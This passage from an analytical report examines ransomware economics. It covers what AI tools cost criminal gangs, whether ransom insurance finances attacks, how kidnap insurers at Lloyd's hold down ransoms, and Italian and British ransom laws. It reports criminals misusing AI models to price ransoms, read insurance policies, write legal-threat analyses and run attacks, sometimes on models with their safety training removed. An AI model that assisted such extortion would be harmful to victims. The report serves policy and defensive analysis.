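
| Ransom | Amount | Times it covers $7,216 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint average, Q3 2026 | $321,000 | 44 |
| The same average, cut by 45 percent | $176,550 | 24 |
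| Coveware median, Q2 2026 | $150,000 | 21 |
| Chainalysis median, 2024 | $12,738 | 1.8 |

If insurance caused the whole gap between what insured and uninsured victims paid in the Dutch files, ransoms would be 45 percent lower without it. Even then, a gang with no insured victims could buy the same AI tools 24 times over with one average payment.

These prices leave little room for insured ransoms to finance AI tools. A gang that has collected one ordinary ransom can already afford them. A newcomer with no savings might struggle to raise $7,216, but hasn't yet received any ransoms, insured or not. The exception would be a criminal who starts with a cheap subscription, collects a first ransom from a victim who could pay only because of insurance, and spends the money on better tools. That could happen, but it would matter only once in each criminal's career.

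### What could still take a lot of money

Extortion gangs buy other things besides AI tools, and some of those could be expensive enough for insured ransoms to matter.

Skilled people were Conti's main expense, and some of the most profitable extortion still depends on them. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the gang took $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, using phone calls and impersonation. That is about $7.7 million per firm, and the total is a quarter of what Chainalysis initially traced to all ransomware gangs in 2025. This kind of extortion needs convincing callers, whom a gang may have to pay well. AI could lower that cost too, since criminals already use it to imitate executives on video calls.

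Access to victims' networks doesn't seem to be a large expense. Many attackers buy it, and it is cheap compared with the ransom, according to Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*). AI doesn't always remove the need for this purchase. *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the gang used a commercial coding agent only after it had received login details or another way in.

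Ransom cover could more plausibly help finance the purchase of undisclosed software flaws. The most valuable ones can sell for more than $1 million, so a gang might need several large ransoms to buy one. A gang such as CL0P can use a single flaw to steal from thousands of organisations. But n0n's files contained no code for exploiting flaws, and AI may bring the price down. Hinton's n0n article cites the security company Cisco Talos, which says that AI is finding flaws at a record pace.

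A gang that runs an unrestricted model privately also has to rent or buy the computers. If a server with eight AI chips rented for $3 per chip per hour, running it day and night would cost about $17,300 a month. That's more than twice n0n's whole AI bill, but one $321,000 ransom would pay for 18 months of it. Training a powerful model from scratch would cost far more, but a gang can download an existing one instead.

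If insured ransoms finance better attacks, the money is more likely to be spent on hiring people and buying software flaws than on AI subscriptions. None of the three cases shows a gang spending money this way.

### How few victims need to pay

The incentive effect needs no shortage of money, so cheap AI doesn't rule it out. In the profit formula, an attack breaks even when the expected ransom equals its cost:

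break-even payment rate = cost of the attack ÷ average payment

In the earlier invented example, an attack cost $5,000 and the average payment was $100,000, which ransom cover raised to $150,000. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the attack to $1,000.

| Cost of attack | Average payment | Break-even payment rate | Profit per attack if 20% pay | Profit per attack if 2% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% | $15,000 | −$3,000 |
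| $5,000 | $150,000 | 3.3% | $25,000 | −$2,000 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $150,000 | 0.7% | $29,000 | $2,000 |

If 20 percent of victims pay, which is close to Coveware's recent figure, ransom cover adds more to the attacker's profit than AI does. If 2 percent pay, the attacker still loses money with ransom cover alone but makes a profit with AI alone. AI therefore matters most in campaigns where many organisations are hit and few victims pay, as seems to be the case with n0n's.

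The less an attack costs, the further payment rates must fall before extortion becomes unprofitable. n0n's AI bill works out at about $78 per listed victim, compared with Galinkin's 2021 estimate of $4,200 for the whole cost of an attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the $78 leaves out wages, servers and all other expenses, but they suggest that the AI itself adds very little to the cost.

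Cheaper attacks also make it profitable to extort smaller firms. If one small firm in ten pays $10,000, an attacker earns an average of $1,000 per attack, so these attacks become profitable if the cost of each falls from $5,000 to $500. Small firms are less likely than large ones to have cyber insurance, so ransom cover is probably a smaller factor in attacks on them. But if a small firm has a policy with a high limit, the attacker may earn much more than $10,000.

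### When AI reads the insurance policy

AI could make insurance more valuable to attackers by helping them find a victim's policy and match their demand to it. Attackers were already using Claude to set ransoms from stolen financial records in 2025, and reading a policy is no harder. Anthropic's simulated examples of Claude's output list budgets, cash holdings and investments but no insurance policy, so the use of AI to exploit policies is still a prediction.

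Attackers can search stolen files for the word "insurance" without AI, but AI can also read thousands of documents in any language and interpret the policy terms. Suppose a policy has an overall limit of $5 million, a ransom sub-limit of $250,000 and a retention of $50,000. An attacker who notices only the overall limit might demand $4 million and get nothing. One who understands the sub-limit might demand $300,000, which the victim would be much more likely to pay because the insurer would cover all but $50,000.

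The LockBit affiliate whom Meurs quoted said the group had no time to prepare for specific targets. AI makes that preparation much faster. Suppose a policy doubles the ransom only if the attacker has read it. Insured victims then pay 10 percent more on average if attackers read one policy in ten, and 90 percent more if they read nine in ten. The Dutch cases date from 2019 to 2022, before most criminals had AI that could do this preparation, so ransom cover may be worth more to attackers now than those cases suggest.

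Gangs are also using AI to make refusing to pay look expensive. Snape (2026), in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, interviewed lawyers at the firm Kennedys who have seen established gangs send victims AI-written analyses of their legal risks. One analysis quoted the maximum fines and ignored the type of data involved and any mitigating factors. The lawyers say the tactic isn't yet widespread.

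Such an analysis could frighten a victim and also raise the ransom an insurer is willing to reimburse. In the earlier example, an insurer that expected $3 million in legal claims saved money by reimbursing any ransom below $1.2 million. If the gang's analysis convinced it that the claims would come to $5 million, that threshold would rise to $2 million. But insurers have lawyers who can spot an exaggerated fine, so a small uninsured firm without a lawyer is probably easier to frighten.

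### Has AI brought in more criminals?

Incident responders disagree about how much AI has changed extortion. Hinton (2026) interviewed Max Henderson, who runs incident response at the consultancy Kroll, for *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*. Henderson thinks AI has opened extortion to lone attackers, including people in struggling economies with little history of hacking. Many gangs formed around an encryption program that others couldn't build, and data theft doesn't need one. Kroll has responded to more than a dozen attacks by AI agents, but it sells help with such attacks and hasn't yet published its figures for 2026.

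Affiliates have a financial reason to leave the gangs and work alone. An affiliate who hands over the usual 20 percent of a $321,000 ransom gives up $64,200, almost nine times n0n's AI bill. If AI can replace what the gang provides, the attacker keeps that money. The Gentlemen, a gang that appeared in September 2025, at one time offered affiliates 90 percent, according to a negotiator on Winchester's panel. But the gang's 10 percent of the same ransom would still be $32,100. So AI can make extortion more profitable for the attacker even if victims pay the same amount.

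Winchester sees less change. She told Hinton that criminals haven't rushed into fully autonomous attacks because "what they have is easy enough; it's working." Travelers counted a record 89 active groups in the second quarter of 2026, but she attributes the record mostly to gangs splitting up and renaming themselves, and doubts that many new people have joined. Twenty groups posted victims for the first time that quarter, and 21 others became inactive.

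Some established criminals also use AI, which doesn't contradict Winchester's point. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on seven more exposed servers that SOCRadar linked to affiliates of those two gangs. The affiliates were using AI, but the number of messages doesn't show whether they needed it.

Victim counts from leak sites can't settle the argument. GuidePoint's count for the third quarter averages 920 victims a month across all gangs, and n0n alone claimed 180 in November, about a fifth of that. One group with AI tools and very few paying victims can therefore make extortion look much more common without adding much to ransom income. Kroll's case records would be better evidence, especially if they included whether lone attackers get paid.

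Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition finds the clearest effect of AI in business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into an email inbox. In Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, the overall frequency of cyber claims is roughly stable from 2022 to 2025, but claims for business email compromise rose 30 percent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Criminals often use this access to trick companies into sending money to the wrong account. That fraud involves no ransom, so ransom cover can't be what attracts them to it. If criminals are adopting AI fastest there, most are probably doing so because the work is easy to automate. Woods's overall figures stop at the end of 2025, though, so they can't rule out the surge in extortion that Henderson describes in 2026.

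### What AI companies can do

AI companies can act on the tools directly, regardless of any change to ransom cover. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 campaign, began building a classifier (a program that flags this kind of activity) and shared technical details with other organisations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted more operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and passed information to authorities and other companies where appropriate.

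Bans are unlikely to stop extortion by making AI too expensive. If they forced n0n to spend ten times as much on AI, one $321,000 ransom would still cover the cost four times over. Bans work better when they interrupt an attack in progress or push the criminal to a less capable model. Sharing information among providers helps bans do this, because n0n's agent had models from seven providers and a ban by one would have left it with six.

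Companies could also verify customers' identities before giving them access to the most capable models, which would make it harder to open accounts under false names. This would help less against accounts opened by someone else, like those Black Basta's leader bought from an online marketplace, or against stolen access of the kind JADEPUFFER was looking for. In those cases the company has verified a real customer, and has to notice that the account's use has suddenly changed a great deal.

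The biggest limit is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers have no account to ban and usually can't see what users are doing. Criminals can also remove the safety training. Most of n0n's AI spending went on models without safety limits, and Henderson says the attackers in Kroll's agent cases used unrestricted underground models. Some criminals sell access to such models. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes one called Luciferus, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Luciferus is sold by subscription.

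Even then, gangs often depend on someone else to run the computers. n0n rented a server for one of its models, and a server rental company can check its customers and close their accounts. A service like Luciferus has operators whom police can try to arrest, and it has to collect subscription fees. But a gang that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware doesn't depend on such companies or services, and the ransoms in GuidePoint's cases are large enough to buy the hardware.

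## How Lloyd's insurers hold down kidnap ransoms

Insurers might be able to limit the size of ransoms, which AI companies can do little about. They have sold kidnap insurance since the 1930s, and most of the ransoms it covers are still small. In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017), the political economist Anja Shortland attributes the small ransoms to private governance, in which the insurers at Lloyd's of London set rules for dealing with kidnappers and enforce them on each other without a government's help.

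### Why one generous ransom costs everyone

Shortland argues that insurers can sell kidnap cover only if kidnaps are rare, ransoms are affordable and predictable, and hostages come home quickly and unharmed. If kidnapping becomes very profitable, more criminals take it up, and premiums rise until customers stop buying or pull their staff out of the area. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017), a blog post with long extracts from Shortland's paper, presents this argument as a reply to the objection that kidnappers will target insured people and demand more from them.

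So insurers as a group want small ransoms, but each insurer can gain by paying a large one. Suppose an insurer ends a case early by overpaying $50,000, which saves it $80,000 in negotiators' fees and other costs. Kidnappers nearby hear about the ransom, and each of the next 40 cases costs $10,000 more. That is $400,000 for the market as a whole. If 20 insurers share the market equally, the one that overpaid bears only $20,000 of the increase and still comes out $10,000 ahead. (All these figures are invented.)

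The insurers can't prevent overpayment with an ordinary contract, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator had overpaid on purpose, as Shortland points out in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016). Shortland's *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* applies the economist Ronald Coase's prediction that a single firm would take over a market like this because it would bear the whole cost of its own mistakes. Lloyd's comes close to a single firm because the about 20 syndicates, or groups of underwriters, that compete there for kidnap business all follow the same rules.

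### The rules of a kidnap negotiation

Shortland (2019) explains in *Held to ransom* that employers don't tell their staff about their kidnap insurance, so a hostage can't reveal it. Negotiators also prefer to have a fairly poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, talk to the kidnappers, who then expect a smaller ransom.

The policy reimburses the ransom only after the family or employer has raised and paid it. Until then they may really be short of cash, which makes it easier to convince the kidnappers that they can't pay more.

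Insurers also keep specialist crisis response companies on retainer. Their consultants check that the caller holds a living hostage, advise on each offer and later arrange the handover. Conversable Economist reproduces Shortland's account of a case in Mexico in which kidnappers seized a company owner, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. The consultant told the family that earlier cases in the area had settled for about $100,000, and added, "we have yet to actually receive an ear". The hostage's brother, the only person who spoke to the kidnappers, offered $40,000, saying the company was short of cash, then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her engagement and wedding rings to bring the offer to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted.

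The shrinking increases let the kidnappers estimate the most they can get. If the offers were $40,000, $70,000, $85,000 and $92,500 (invented figures), each increase would be half the one before, and the kidnappers could work out that they would never get much more than $100,000. People in the business call this "wringing the towel dry". The kidnappers keep pressing for more until the extra money no longer covers the cost of guarding and feeding the hostage.

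Two other rules limit what kidnappers can gain by squeezing the family. The family should never offer more money in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would then threaten again. The final ransom should cover the kidnappers' costs without leaving them a profit, so that it doesn't draw other criminals into kidnapping.

There is some evidence that delay itself lowers ransoms. In *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) studied thousands of captives ransomed from Barbary pirates between 1575 and 1692. Using differences in delay that were plausibly unrelated to each captive's worth, they found that longer negotiations led to smaller ransoms. Much of the effect came from signalling, since a buyer who is willing to wait seems unable or unwilling to pay more.

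The consultant in Mexico knew the going rate because insurers at Lloyd's discreetly share what each case settled for. They also share information about the people they deal with, so that a kidnapper who kills hostages or a courier who steals a ransom will find it harder to do business next time.

Finally, the market is small enough for its members to punish anyone who breaks the rules. Shortland says that Lloyd's underwriters write or reinsure all kidnap insurance. They can shut out a colleague who gives false information or leaks it to outsiders, and Lloyd's can exclude a whole syndicate that ignores the protocol. An excluded insurer would struggle to price its policies, because victims rarely talk about what they paid. Shortland adds in *Kidnap* that a negotiator who pays a huge ransom faces professional consequences. None of these penalties requires the proof that a court would require.

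### How strong the evidence is

Shortland reports that 97.5 percent of the hostages in these cases come home alive. Most kidnappings end with a ransom of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta released hostages within a week for about $10,000 each. In Yemen, kidnappers who had demanded $500,000 for an aid worker settled after 36 days for a new generator for their village.

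These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of the insurers' rules. That would require comparing the survival rate of insured hostages with that of similar uninsured ones. Kidnappers may have more to gain from keeping employees of foreign companies alive than other victims, and $10,000 may simply be a good ransom for a kidnapper in a poor region.

Shortland mainly compares insured kidnappings with terrorist ones, where the law bars insurers and governments sometimes negotiate instead. Ransoms in terrorist cases can reach millions of dollars, and more hostages die. She blames governments' large budgets and their hurry to settle. But terrorists also want prisoners freed or policies changed, and may gain from killing a hostage in public, so the absence of insurers is not the only difference.

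Ransoms are also only part of what criminals earn. Insurers first try to prevent kidnaps by connecting customers with security consultants, who know which local strongmen can guarantee safety. The consultants may advise customers to use a certain taxi company, hire certain guards or fund a community project, and Shortland acknowledges that some of these arrangements are disguised protection payments. If a company pays a militia $50,000 a year for "security" and nobody is kidnapped, the militia earns $50,000 a year without any ransom being paid.

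### Somali piracy: the hard case

Somali pirates held captured ships and their crews, sometimes for more than a year. Ransoms rose enormously even though the ships were often insured. The World Bank's *Pirate Trails* (2013) reports that owners could cover piracy under their ordinary hull policy, a war risk policy or a separate kidnap policy.

| Year | Ships hijacked | Average ransom |
|---|---|---|
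| 2008 | 42 | $1.44 million |
| 2009 | 48 | $2.20 million |
| 2010 | 50 | $3.67 million |
| 2011 | 31 | $5.04 million |
| 2012 | 15 | $4.04 million |

The average ransom had been only $390,000 in 2005. Pirates collected between $339 million and $413 million from 2005 to 2012. Their best year was 2011, even though hijackings had begun to fall, because they had started it with 28 captured ships still to sell back. Another estimate, on the shipping news site gCaptain, is much higher, with an average ransom of $5.4 million in 2010 and a record of $9.5 million for a South Korean oil tanker, but both sources show a steep rise.

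Shortland thinks the system failed because people outside it ignored the rules. In an interview with King's College London, she said Somali piracy had existed for centuries without paying well. In the quiet years, she said, everyone had insurance, and the insurers' specialists settled the few cases cheaply. Then some impatient shipowners and inexperienced governments paid high ransoms to end cases quickly, and attacks soared.

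London law firms that handled hijackings told the World Bank that the shipowner usually controlled the discussion about the ransom. Pirates often knew what rival gangs had received and wanted at least as much for a similar ship, according to a study of 179 hijackings described in Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* (2014).

Shipowners had a good reason to settle quickly. If a hypothetical ship earns $30,000 a day, two more months of bargaining cost the owner $1.8 million, so paying an extra $1 million to get the ship back now saves $800,000. A company whose engineer is kidnapped can usually keep operating, so it has less financial reason to hurry.

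Slow bargaining didn't obviously work in Somalia either. Pirates held the ships they released in 2008 for an average of three months and those they released in 2012 for 13 months, while the average ransom nearly tripled, according to Maritime Professional's *Financial Aspects of Piracy Explained* (2013). In the study of 179 hijackings, ransoms tended to be highest after talks of intermediate length. This evidence doesn't prove that delay was useless, since well-organised pirates could both wait longer and demand more. The Barbary study is better evidence on whether delay works because it tried to separate the effect of delay from that of the captive's value.

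The boom ended because hijacking became much harder. The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped* credits naval patrols, armed guards and other protection on ships, new legal tools for prosecuting pirates, and regional prisons to hold them. Pirates hijacked only two ships between 2013 and 2023. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Face Tougher Times as Somali Piracy Drops* (2012) reports that insurers helped by rewarding protection, with owners who had armed guards able to negotiate discounts of up to 50 percent on their premiums.

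Somalia is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Lloyd's can hold down ransoms wherever it sells insurance. Lloyd's rules seem to work only if the insurer's negotiator runs the talks and the victim can wait. Somalia is weaker evidence against the claim that the rules work when people follow them, because many shipowners apparently didn't. But if every high ransom is blamed on someone breaking the rules, no case could ever show that the rules don't work. A fairer test would take ships of similar value and compare the ransoms paid when a kidnap negotiator ran the talks with those paid when the owner did.

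The end of the boom is also evidence on the financing effect. The World Bank warned in 2013 that the pirates' financiers had collected so much money that the fall in attacks might be "only a temporary break". Yet hijackings almost stopped for a decade. The financiers probably still had money for boats and weapons, but attacks were no longer likely to be profitable, so in this case at least, the incentive mattered more than the money they had saved.

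### Which rules carry over to ransomware

Some Lloyd's insurers tried to use the kidnap rules against hackers. From around 2000 they sold cyber extortion cover as an extension of their kidnap policies and sent the same crisis responders to handle the cases. American insurers instead built their cyber policies around lawsuits over leaked data, and this approach prevailed. Chubb, a leading kidnap insurer, began covering extortion under its cyber policy in 2009, and the kidnap extensions lasted only until about 2019 in Europe.

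For years, hard bargaining cost more than it saved. In 2016, a public utility in Lansing, Michigan, paid a $25,000 ransom, but the attack cost it $2.4 million in total. Negotiating the ransom down to zero would have cut that total by only about 1 percent, and a few more days offline could easily have wiped out the saving.

In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland criticises insurers for paying these small ransoms without question to keep businesses running, while the ransoms "kept growing and growing". Each quick payment made sense for the firm and its insurer but made the next attack more attractive, which is the same problem kidnap insurers have. Shortland also thinks insurance encourages hackers to run their business better, because victims will pay only if they expect to get their data back.

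She compared the two markets in RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which she wrote with Tom Keatinge and Jamie MacColl after a workshop with 25 specialists in kidnapping and ransomware. The specialists agreed that the crimes were too different for the kidnap protocol to serve as a blueprint. Some of the protocol's rules apply to ransomware much better than others.

**Secrecy** about the insurance policy mostly fails against hackers. A company can hide the policy from its employees, but a hacker who has broken into its network may find it. Storing the policy off the network takes little effort and is worth doing. However, the hacker can also read the accounts and set the ransom as a percentage of turnover, so even a company with a well-hidden policy can't credibly claim that it has little money.

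**Reimbursement after payment** is already normal in cyber insurance, as in Lake City, but it does less to hold down ransoms in cyber cases, for the same reason. The brother in Mexico could claim that the firm was short of cash, since the kidnappers couldn't check, but a company can't easily say this to an extortionist who has seen its bank statements.

The use of specialist negotiators transfers best to cyber extortion, since cyber insurers already choose the response firms on their panels and could drop those that overpay. But these negotiators have no agreed method, and MacColl found that the lack of clear negotiation protocols made it hard to develop shared good practice. At first, the lawyers who usually lead the response also had little experience of bargaining with criminals.

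**Slow offers** are difficult when losses mount by the hour. Suppose hackers demand $1 million from a firm that is losing $100,000 a day, and a negotiator could get the ransom down to $100,000 in 16 days, as in Mexico. If everything works again as soon as the firm pays, the choice looks like this:

| | Pay at once | Bargain for 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Firm loses $100,000 a day | $1 million | $1.7 million |
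| Firm loses $20,000 a day | $1 million | $420,000 |

An insurer that covers lost business bears much the same loss as the firm, so it also has a reason to settle quickly when an attack stops the firm's work. If the firm has backups that keep most of its work going, its negotiator has more time. Security rules that require policyholders to keep such backups can therefore lower ransoms even when a firm pays.

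Delay is less of a problem for the victim in pure data theft, who can keep working, but it also puts less pressure on the criminals. Kidnappers have to feed and guard a hostage every day, while a gang can store stolen files for almost nothing. RUSI's report found that the people handling ransomware cases had identified no tactics for driving down ransoms in data theft cases.

Attackers' low costs also make it very hard to keep them from profiting. On Galinkin's 2021 figures, an attacker broke even at a ransom of about $13,900, and AI has probably lowered that amount since. The median payment among Coveware's clients was $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, so negotiators would have to cut it by another 91 percent to reach even the 2021 break-even point.

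**Shared information** carries over to cyber insurance in part. Response firms tell each other which gangs provide working decryption keys, and sometimes share keys that work for several victims. But lawyers keep many details confidential to protect their clients from lawsuits, and gangs change their names, which makes records about them less useful. Pain and Noordhoek, writing for the insurers' association, accept that cyber insurers have limited ways to share intelligence about attacks.

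Cyber insurance falls furthest short of kidnap insurance in **punishing defectors**. No organisation can exclude a cyber insurer for paying too much, as Lloyd's can in kidnap insurance. Many insurers also compete for cyber customers, and one that insisted on weeks of bargaining could lose business to a rival that approved payment in days. The number of insurers is only part of the problem, since about 20 syndicates compete for kidnap business, and Pain and Noordhoek describe the cyber market as fairly concentrated.

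### Could cyber insurers agree on common standards?

Given these differences, the RUSI report argues that cyber insurers could agree on their own standards for preventing, containing and resolving attacks, without having to copy the kidnap protocol. They could also create institutions to enforce those standards, perhaps with governments' help. For example, if every insurer required customers to test their backups and keep them offline, more victims could refuse to pay or at least take their time.

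Competition makes such agreements fragile. If a strict backup rule costs a customer $30,000 a year and lowers its premium by only $10,000, the customer will prefer an insurer without the rule, even if the rule would also protect other firms by making ransomware less profitable. Insurers could impose login checks after 2020 because cover was scarce, and some underwriters doubted that the requirement would last once cover became plentiful again. Prices have since fallen, so insurers now have less power to insist on such rules.

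Insurers have made some progress through voluntary guidance. In 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, advised insurers to explore alternatives to paying, share information with the authorities and avoid payments to sanctioned groups. British insurers later issued guidance with the National Cyber Security Centre, but The Record reported that this guidance left out several of RUSI's 2023 recommendations.

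Governments could supply some of what Lloyd's provides for kidnap insurance. If victims had to report every demand and payment, negotiators could learn what each gang usually accepts without relying on rivals to tell them. A legal safe harbour, which would protect firms from some lawsuits if they cooperated with the police, would give lawyers less reason to settle quickly and keep quiet. Some victims would still want to pay for silence to avoid angering their customers.

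Insurers' standards would bind only their own policyholders, but insured victims paid most of the ransom money in the Dutch police files. If negotiators had brought insured victims' ransoms down to what comparable uninsured victims paid, the total in those files would have fallen by almost half. This is true whether or not insurance caused the higher payments.

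## Banning kidnap ransoms and their insurance: Italy and Britain

Unlike voluntary standards, criminal law binds insurers. In 1991 Italy tried to stop families from paying kidnappers and also banned kidnap insurance. In 2015 Britain made it a crime for an insurer to reimburse a ransom paid to terrorists.

### What Italy's law says

Gangs in Italy kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom in the 1970s and 1980s. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) attributes more than two thirds of 654 cases to Calabrian gangs, presumably part of the ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. These gangs often seized people in the rich north and hid them in the Aspromonte mountains, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south.

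The government issued a decree in January 1991, and parliament converted it into law that March. The text, Giustizia.it's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991), has these main provisions:

- A judge must freeze the assets of the victim, the victim's spouse, and any relatives and in-laws who live with them. The judge may also freeze other people's assets if they seem likely to go towards a ransom. The freeze lasts up to a year, is renewable, and ends when the kidnapping does.
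- Anyone who helps to get a ransom to the kidnappers commits a crime, except for close relatives.
- Kidnap insurance is void. An Italian who buys ransom cover for a kidnapping in Italy, even from a foreign insurer, faces one to three years in prison.
- Anyone who knows about a kidnapping and doesn't report it faces up to three years in prison, again except for close relatives.
- Prosecutors can ask a judge to approve a controlled ransom payment to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers, and special units bring the different police forces together.

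A wife who borrowed money from a friend and paid her husband's kidnappers would therefore commit no crime, but the friend might. The friend also couldn't sue for repayment, because any contract made to raise a ransom is void.

### Did the law end the kidnappings?

*Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione* (Mazzenzana, 2017) reproduces a 1998 report by the Italian parliament's Antimafia Commission that counts the people kidnapped for ransom each year. The number peaked at 75 in 1977.

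| Before the law | Victims | Under the law | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 19 | 1991 | 12 |
| 1985 | 9 | 1992 | 7 |
| 1986 | 18 | 1993 | 9 |
| 1987 | 14 | 1994 | 5 |
| 1988 | 14 | 1995 | 2 |
| 1989 | 10 | 1996 | 1 |
| 1990 | 7 | 1997 | 4 |

Most of the fall in kidnappings came too early for the law to have caused it. Kidnappers took an average of 52 people a year from 1975 to 1983, 13 a year from 1984 to 1990, and just under 6 a year from 1991 to 1997. About 84 percent of the fall from the first period to the last had happened before 1991.

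The law could still have caused the rest of the fall. If kidnappers had gone on taking 13 people a year, there would have been 91 victims from 1991 to 1997 instead of 40. But the number had already been falling by about 5 percent a year from 1985 to 1990, and if that had continued, there would have been about 40 victims anyway. There were too few cases to tell which would have happened.

Families who stopped reporting kidnappings could also have made the law look more effective than it was. Barbieri and Mete say that families reported almost all kidnappings because they found the crime completely unacceptable. But in March 2000 Italy's chief anti-mafia prosecutor, Pier Luigi Vigna, warned that some "lightning" kidnappings, which end before a judge can freeze any assets, might go unreported, according to a press report reproduced by Messina Antiusura (2022). If families had hidden half of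 all kidnappings after 1991, the true average would have been about 11 victims a year. Most of the fall since the late 1980s would then disappear, but the much larger fall before it would remain.

Better policing probably explains some of the earlier decline. Gangs of travelling fairground workers carried out many kidnappings in northern Italy between 1975 and 1983, and the Antimafia Commission says these ended after the courts convicted the main organisers. In January 1990, a year before the law, the Carabinieri (Italy's military police) killed four members of a gang that was trying to kidnap a woman near the Swiss border. The 1991 law also improved coordination between police forces, so if it did reduce kidnapping, its policing measures may have mattered more than the freeze.

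A prosecutor told the commission that the 'Ndrangheta gave up kidnapping in 1991 because it had come to dominate the cocaine trade, which earned far more and attracted less attention. A peace deal between its clans that year gave it another reason to avoid publicity. Barbieri and Mete think the drugs trade explains only part of the decline in kidnapping, and that political pressure mattered more. That pressure grew after 1988, when a gang kidnapped a young man called Cesare Casella and held him for 743 days.

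Casella's family paid one billion lire in August 1988, but the kidnappers demanded more. The magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, more than two years before the law made this compulsory. The freeze didn't bring a quick release, and Casella escaped in January 1990.

Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that some ransoms were still paid after 1991 and that officials kept using secret channels to the kidnappers, which could have badly weakened the law. The victims of six kidnappings in Calabria in 1992 and 1993 weren't rich, and the prosecutor thought the kidnappers expected someone else to pay if the family couldn't. Many people at the time believed that the state had paid some ransoms. The commission concluded that the state hadn't paid any in those years, and that kidnappers stopped when they realised this.

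By 1997 some senators wanted to change the policy. *Abrogazione dell’articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8* (Martelli, 1997) proposed abolishing the freeze because it had failed to help solve the problem. Another bill, published by the Senato della Repubblica, would have let judges decide case by case.

There is better evidence that the law shortened kidnappings. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived, and found that those after the law were significantly shorter. In their model, a kidnapper holds the victim for another day if the family's offer is likely to rise by enough to justify the risk. A family that can't sell its house has less to add, so the kidnapper gains less by waiting. But the study compares kidnappings before and after 1991,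 so other changes around that time could have contributed.

Italy's insurance ban began at the same time as the freeze, so this evidence can't show what would happen if a government banned only the insurance.

### What the ransoms paid for

Italy provides strong evidence that ransoms finance other crime. The Antimafia Commission found that 'Ndrangheta clans used ransoms to buy trucks and diggers and compete for public building contracts. The clans put a larger share of the money into smuggling cigarettes and then into buying drugs, and many had completed several profitable kidnappings before they moved into large-scale trafficking. Locals in the Calabrian town of Bovalino call one neighbourhood Paul Getty, after the teenager whose family paid 1.7 billion lire in 1973.

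This is much closer to what critics of ransom cover fear than anything in Conti's accounts. The clans used ransom money to enter the drug trade, where buying in bulk takes a lot of capital. n0n's AI bill, by contrast, was about $7,200. Italy's history makes it plausible that criminals reinvest ransoms in whatever pays best, but they need ransom money only if the next business is expensive to enter.

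### Britain's offence for insurers

Britain's ban is much narrower. Paying a ransom is not in itself illegal there. The Court of Appeal held in a case about Somali pirates that such payments aren't against public policy, according to RUSI's *Kidnap for Ransom*. Paying terrorists was already a crime, but the government saw "a small risk" that people with kidnap insurance could exploit unclear rules on reimbursement, according to its *CTS Bill Factsheet 9 Kidnap and Ransom*. The *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* say that victims might find it easier to pay if they expected a refund, which is the same argument critics make about ransom cover.

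The offence is in section 17A of the Terrorism Act 2000, under *Part III Terrorist Property* (2000). An insurer commits it if three things are true:

1. The insurer makes a payment under an insurance contract.
2. The payment refunds a ransom, or anything else of value, that someone has given or will give to meet a demand made "wholly or partly for the purposes of terrorism".
3. The insurer, or whoever authorises the payment on its behalf, knows this or has reasonable cause to suspect it.

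An insurer meets the third condition if it had reasonable cause to suspect a link to terrorism, even if it suspected nothing. Suppose a consultant's report names the kidnappers as a branch of al-Qaeda, and a claims manager approves the refund without reading the report. The manager didn't know who the kidnappers were, but the report gave reasonable cause to suspect the link. If there had been no sign of a link to terrorism, the refund would have been legal.

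The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, and directors can be liable if they agreed to the payment or allowed it through neglect. According to the official commentary on the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*, the offence also covers reinsurance and payments arranged abroad. A court can also order forfeiture of the amount refunded.

No prosecution under section 17A appears to be publicly known. Insurers may be obeying the law, or those who break it may not be getting caught. The law firm HFW said in *Counter Terrorism and Security Bill* (2014) that leading British kidnap insurers already had strict checks to avoid paying terrorists. If so, the offence probably changed little. HFW also worried that the offence could deprive hostages' families of professional help, and in *UK Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill* (2014) it criticised the wording about demands made "partly" for terrorism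 as vague.

### Does refusing to pay reduce kidnapping?

Both laws are based on the idea that kidnappers will take fewer people if they expect to gain less. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this idea in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* by comparing three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions to terrorists. They used a statistical model of the average rate of kidnappings to look for the points at which that rate changed.

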